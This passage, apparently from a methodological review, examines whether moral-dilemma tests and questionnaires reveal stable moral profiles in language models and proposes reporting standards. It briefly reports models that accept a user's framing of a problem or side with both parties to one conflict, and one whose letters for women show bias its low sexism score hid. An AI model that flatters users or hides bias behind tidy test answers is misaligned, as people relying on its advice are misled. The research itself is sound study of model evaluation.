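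*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) asked each question in several forms to account for the effects of wording. It used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a two-part questionnaire designed for people. Five statements concern impartial beneficence, the idea that everyone's welfare counts equally. Four concern instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

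Marraffini and colleagues had 15 models rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. They wrote six versions of the instructions, which varied the order of the answers and whether they were words or numbers. In some versions, 1 meant "strongly agree". They ran each version ten times, for 540 replies per model, and averaged the results. Most models rejected instrumental harm more firmly than people did, and many endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly. Ninety new statements gave similar averages in the nine models that received them.

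Marraffini and colleagues discarded five of the 30 scores (two for each model) as too inconsistent to interpret. Omitting them was better than reporting meaningless averages, but the criterion was crude. They chose the cutoff by eye, as they acknowledge, and the spread they report combines replies to different statements. A model that never changed its answers, fully agreeing with two of the instrumental-harm statements and fully disagreeing with the other two, would have a standard deviation of 3, higher than that of any discarded score.

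The six versions also can't cancel out a general tendency to agree, because agreeing with any of the nine statements counts as utilitarian. But that tendency would raise both scores, so it can't explain why many models scored high on one part and low on the other.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. When they rephrased the items, most models kept their answers about as often as the 150 people who answered both versions. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

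These figures measure changed answers, not changed scores, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a total score. But a model that favors whichever option comes last will shift in the same direction on every item, which changes its total. There is therefore good evidence that scores change for some older and smaller models, especially when researchers change the answer format.

### Objections to the argument

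A model's chance of answering "yes" could be a lasting disposition even if its verdicts vary between runs, just as a coin can have a fixed 57.5% chance of landing heads. Changing verdicts therefore don't show that the model lacks a disposition. But a single run can't measure one, since nobody can estimate a coin's bias from a few tosses. The probability also has to stay stable when the dilemma is reworded before it is much evidence about morality, and GPT-4o's chance of endorsing pulling the lever changed with the wording.

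Changing verdicts may also mean that the model rates the two options almost equally. This would fit the finding in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that rewording mostly flips verdicts that also vary under resampling. The correlations range from 0.37 to 0.71 depending on the model, but these are probably underestimates because three runs give a noisy measure of consistency. Still, a near tie would not justify the "utilitarian" or "deontological" label that a single run would suggest.

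If near ties caused the changes, we might expect models to choose a tie when offered that option. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model judged the same 14 pairs 60 times. Depending on the model, between 0.2% and 6.2% of answers went against the majority choice, compared with 17.3% among people.

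Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it regularly, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it the most of any model, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin with a statement such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

This doesn't refute the near-tie explanation, because most of these models were also steady and had few changes to explain. A direct test would offer the coin to a model whose verdicts vary, on the dilemma where they vary. But the results give reason to doubt that a steady verdict means an easy case. In another part of the study, the two DeepSeek models always preferred the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits, and a rule based on only one attribute will rarely produce a tie.

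It is less clear that the models should have chosen the coin. Dickerson and colleagues think human indecision may be a sign of unresolved moral conflict. But people may instead choose the coin because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome, as Hosseini suggests in *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State article (Fetzer 2026). An adviser that copied this habit would not necessarily give better advice.

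People's judgments are unstable too. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found this for sacrificial dilemmas, and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites several studies that found it for kidney allocation. If people can have moral profiles despite this instability, perhaps models can too. But a single short test would not establish a person's profile or a model's. We usually learn people's values from years of their conduct, and researchers have no such record for a model they have just tested.

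There is also reason to hold a model to a stricter standard. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi, a model the research institute AllenAI trained on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments. Delphi rejected the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions. It also rejected the statement that such an action may be wrong, though one of the two must be true.

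Fraser and colleagues accept that people also contradict themselves, but quote the critic Jaques's remark that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." We might excuse a friend whose advice changes from day to day, but a hospital whose rules led to opposite decisions for identical patients would owe them an explanation. A chatbot is more like the hospital because one model advises a great many people.

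Treating a model as a policy leaves open whether it has a stable profile, because a policy can be steady or erratic. But it means researchers need to measure how the model answers everyone who asks, in all the wordings they use, and one run of one battery is a very small sample of those answers. Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model's repeated answers with those of many people on similar grounds, since an institution might send all its cases to a single system.

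Finally, newer models flip less often, and this objection succeeds against the argument from unreliability. For a model with a flip rate of 1%, random error in a single run's score is only about two points, so a run with balanced wording could give a good estimate of how the model answers those dilemmas. A good estimate would not by itself show that the score reveals a moral profile.

### When a reliable score still misleads

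A model's answers can easily be made more consistent without being improved. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt for Gemma-4 4B, without any training. Reversing the options on ambiguous scenarios then changed 2.1% of its verdicts, down from 14.3%. But on requests for everyday advice, the model accepted the user's framing of the problem 29.0% of the time, up from 5.2%. Even arbitrary examples cut the share of verdicts changed by reversing the options to 4.3%, while the model sided with both narrators of the same conflict slightly more often than before.

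Consistency may also come from memorized text. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 66 used fixed test cases, and *Beyond Verdicts* warns that newer models may have seen widely available ones during training. A model that had learned the usual answer to the trolley problem would give the same verdict on every retest.

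One way to check is to change a dilemma so that the answer should change. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues did this with 30 short descriptions of good and bad behavior in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). They changed a few words, sometimes just one letter, to alter the meaning. Four models and 374 people rated how ethical the behavior was, from −4 to +4. The table gives average ratings before and after the change for three of the descriptions.

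| Original behavior | Changed to | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | To kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all 30 descriptions, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original and changed versions correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people's. The model's results would look like high reliability to someone who didn't know that the changes altered the descriptions' meaning.

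Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models respond to similar text more than to similar meaning. Four models, none of them recent, are too few to support such a general conclusion. Llama 3.1 70B was already more responsive than GPT-4o-mini, with an average change of 1.18 points. But the method is useful for any model. For example, a researcher could add to the switch dilemma that the five people on the track are already dead. A model that still recommends killing the one person is probably repeating a familiar answer.

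Similar scores across different dilemmas don't necessarily reveal a stable moral profile. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' moral reasoning on six dilemmas using Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Every model had a consistency coefficient above 0.90, while coefficients for humans are typically well below 0.60. The paper interprets this as a lack of sensitivity to context. A coherent moral outlook could also produce similar scores, so the coefficient alone can't show whether a model is applying a principle or repeating a habitual way of speaking.

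Scores can also mislead if researchers leave out refusals. When Himmelreich sent the short footbridge prompt to o3-mini 100 times, the model answered "yes" twice and "no" 12 times, and refused the other 86 requests. Without the refusals, the score is 14% in favor of the push. When the prompt described the scene instead, the model never refused and favored the push 71% of the time. The 14 clear answers to the short prompt were evidently a poor predictor of the model's answers when it did not refuse. Himmelreich argues that a refusal is not evidence of a moral stance, and that researchers should analyze refusals instead of excluding them.

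An average score can also hide a consistent pattern of verdicts. Suppose half of a battery consists of variants of the switch dilemma and half of variants of the footbridge dilemma. A model that always accepts the sacrifice in the switch variants and always rejects it in the footbridge variants scores 50%, which is also the average score of a model that answers at random. The consistent model may well have a moral profile, but it is visible only in the separate answers.

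A clear pattern on sacrificial dilemmas would not show that a model is utilitarian. At most, these dilemmas measure its tolerance for harming some people to help others. Delphi's answers agreed with every statement about impartial beneficence on the Oxford scale and with none about instrumental harm, so sacrificial dilemmas alone would have missed its most utilitarian answers. Himmelreich notes that in people, utilitarian-seeming answers can accompany self-centered attitudes, which are the opposite of utilitarian impartiality.

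The most useful test of a profile is whether it predicts something new. Delphi's profile had mixed success. Because Delphi rejected instrumental harm, Fraser and colleagues expected it to oppose the sacrifice in ten dilemmas, and it did so in all but the switch dilemma. They call this an inconsistency, though people also accept the switch more readily than the push.

The profile predicted Delphi's verdicts less well outside sacrificial dilemmas. Delphi's answers to other questionnaires stressed harm and personal freedom, so Fraser and colleagues expected it to tolerate acts that are disgusting but harm nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car killed it. Delphi condemned all five acts of this kind that they tested.

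Jung and colleagues tested whether models' scores predicted their behavior in more realistic tasks. They compared sexism scores with the language models used in reference letters for men and women, racism scores with the neighborhoods models recommended to Black and white users, and moral value scores with the advice models gave on everyday dilemmas. The correlations were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but used many words about warmth and generosity in its letters for women.

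With only 16 models in these comparisons, chance could produce correlations between about −0.5 and 0.5, so the negative results may not mean much. Attenuation could also have weakened a real connection. Even so, the tests don't support using questionnaire scores to predict behavior. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about sensitive topics trigger safeguards that an ordinary task does not. Their study did not include sacrificial dilemmas, but these could have the same effect because models can easily recognize them as moral tests.

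### What a published profile should report

In the review by Snoswell and colleagues, only 28 of the 69 papers tested whether a model's judgments were consistent across repeated questions or similar scenarios. A paper that attributes a moral profile to a model needs to give readers enough information to judge whether another test would produce a similar profile.

A paper that claims a dilemma battery reveals a stable moral profile should state how many times the researchers repeated each question in a fresh conversation and how often the verdict flipped. A claim about one dilemma needs more repeats than an average over a large battery. The paper should also list every form of the question and give the result for each, as well as the overall average. The forms should reverse the meaning of "yes" and the order of the options, and some dilemmas should include a version with a changed fact that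 ought to change the verdict.

Readers also need to know whether the model saw other dilemmas first, what instructions it had, and whether the results held when a user argued back or stated an opinion. A study that tested only isolated questions should limit its claim to them.

Refusals and undecided answers need their own columns. Where they are common, the paper can report the lowest and highest possible scores, depending on how these answers are counted. For o3-mini's 100 replies to the short footbridge prompt, the score in favor of the push is 2% if every refusal counts as a "no" and 88% if every refusal counts as a "yes". Such a wide range is a good reason not to publish a single score.

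The paper should give the model's exact version, the temperature, the reasoning setting, the dates of testing and any system fingerprint the service returns, because the model's name alone is not enough to identify it. Himmelreich also recommends registering the prompts in advance, because a researcher who tries several wordings can otherwise publish only the one with the most striking result.

The margin of error should reflect the number of dilemmas as well as the number of replies. Researchers might cautiously report that a hypothetical model endorsed the sacrifice in 58% of its clear verdicts on ten named dilemmas, with results ranging from 44% to 69% across eight forms of the question, and that it refused 6% of requests. To call the model "utilitarian", they would also need to predict its verdicts on new dilemmas and its advice in ordinary conversations, and then check those predictions.
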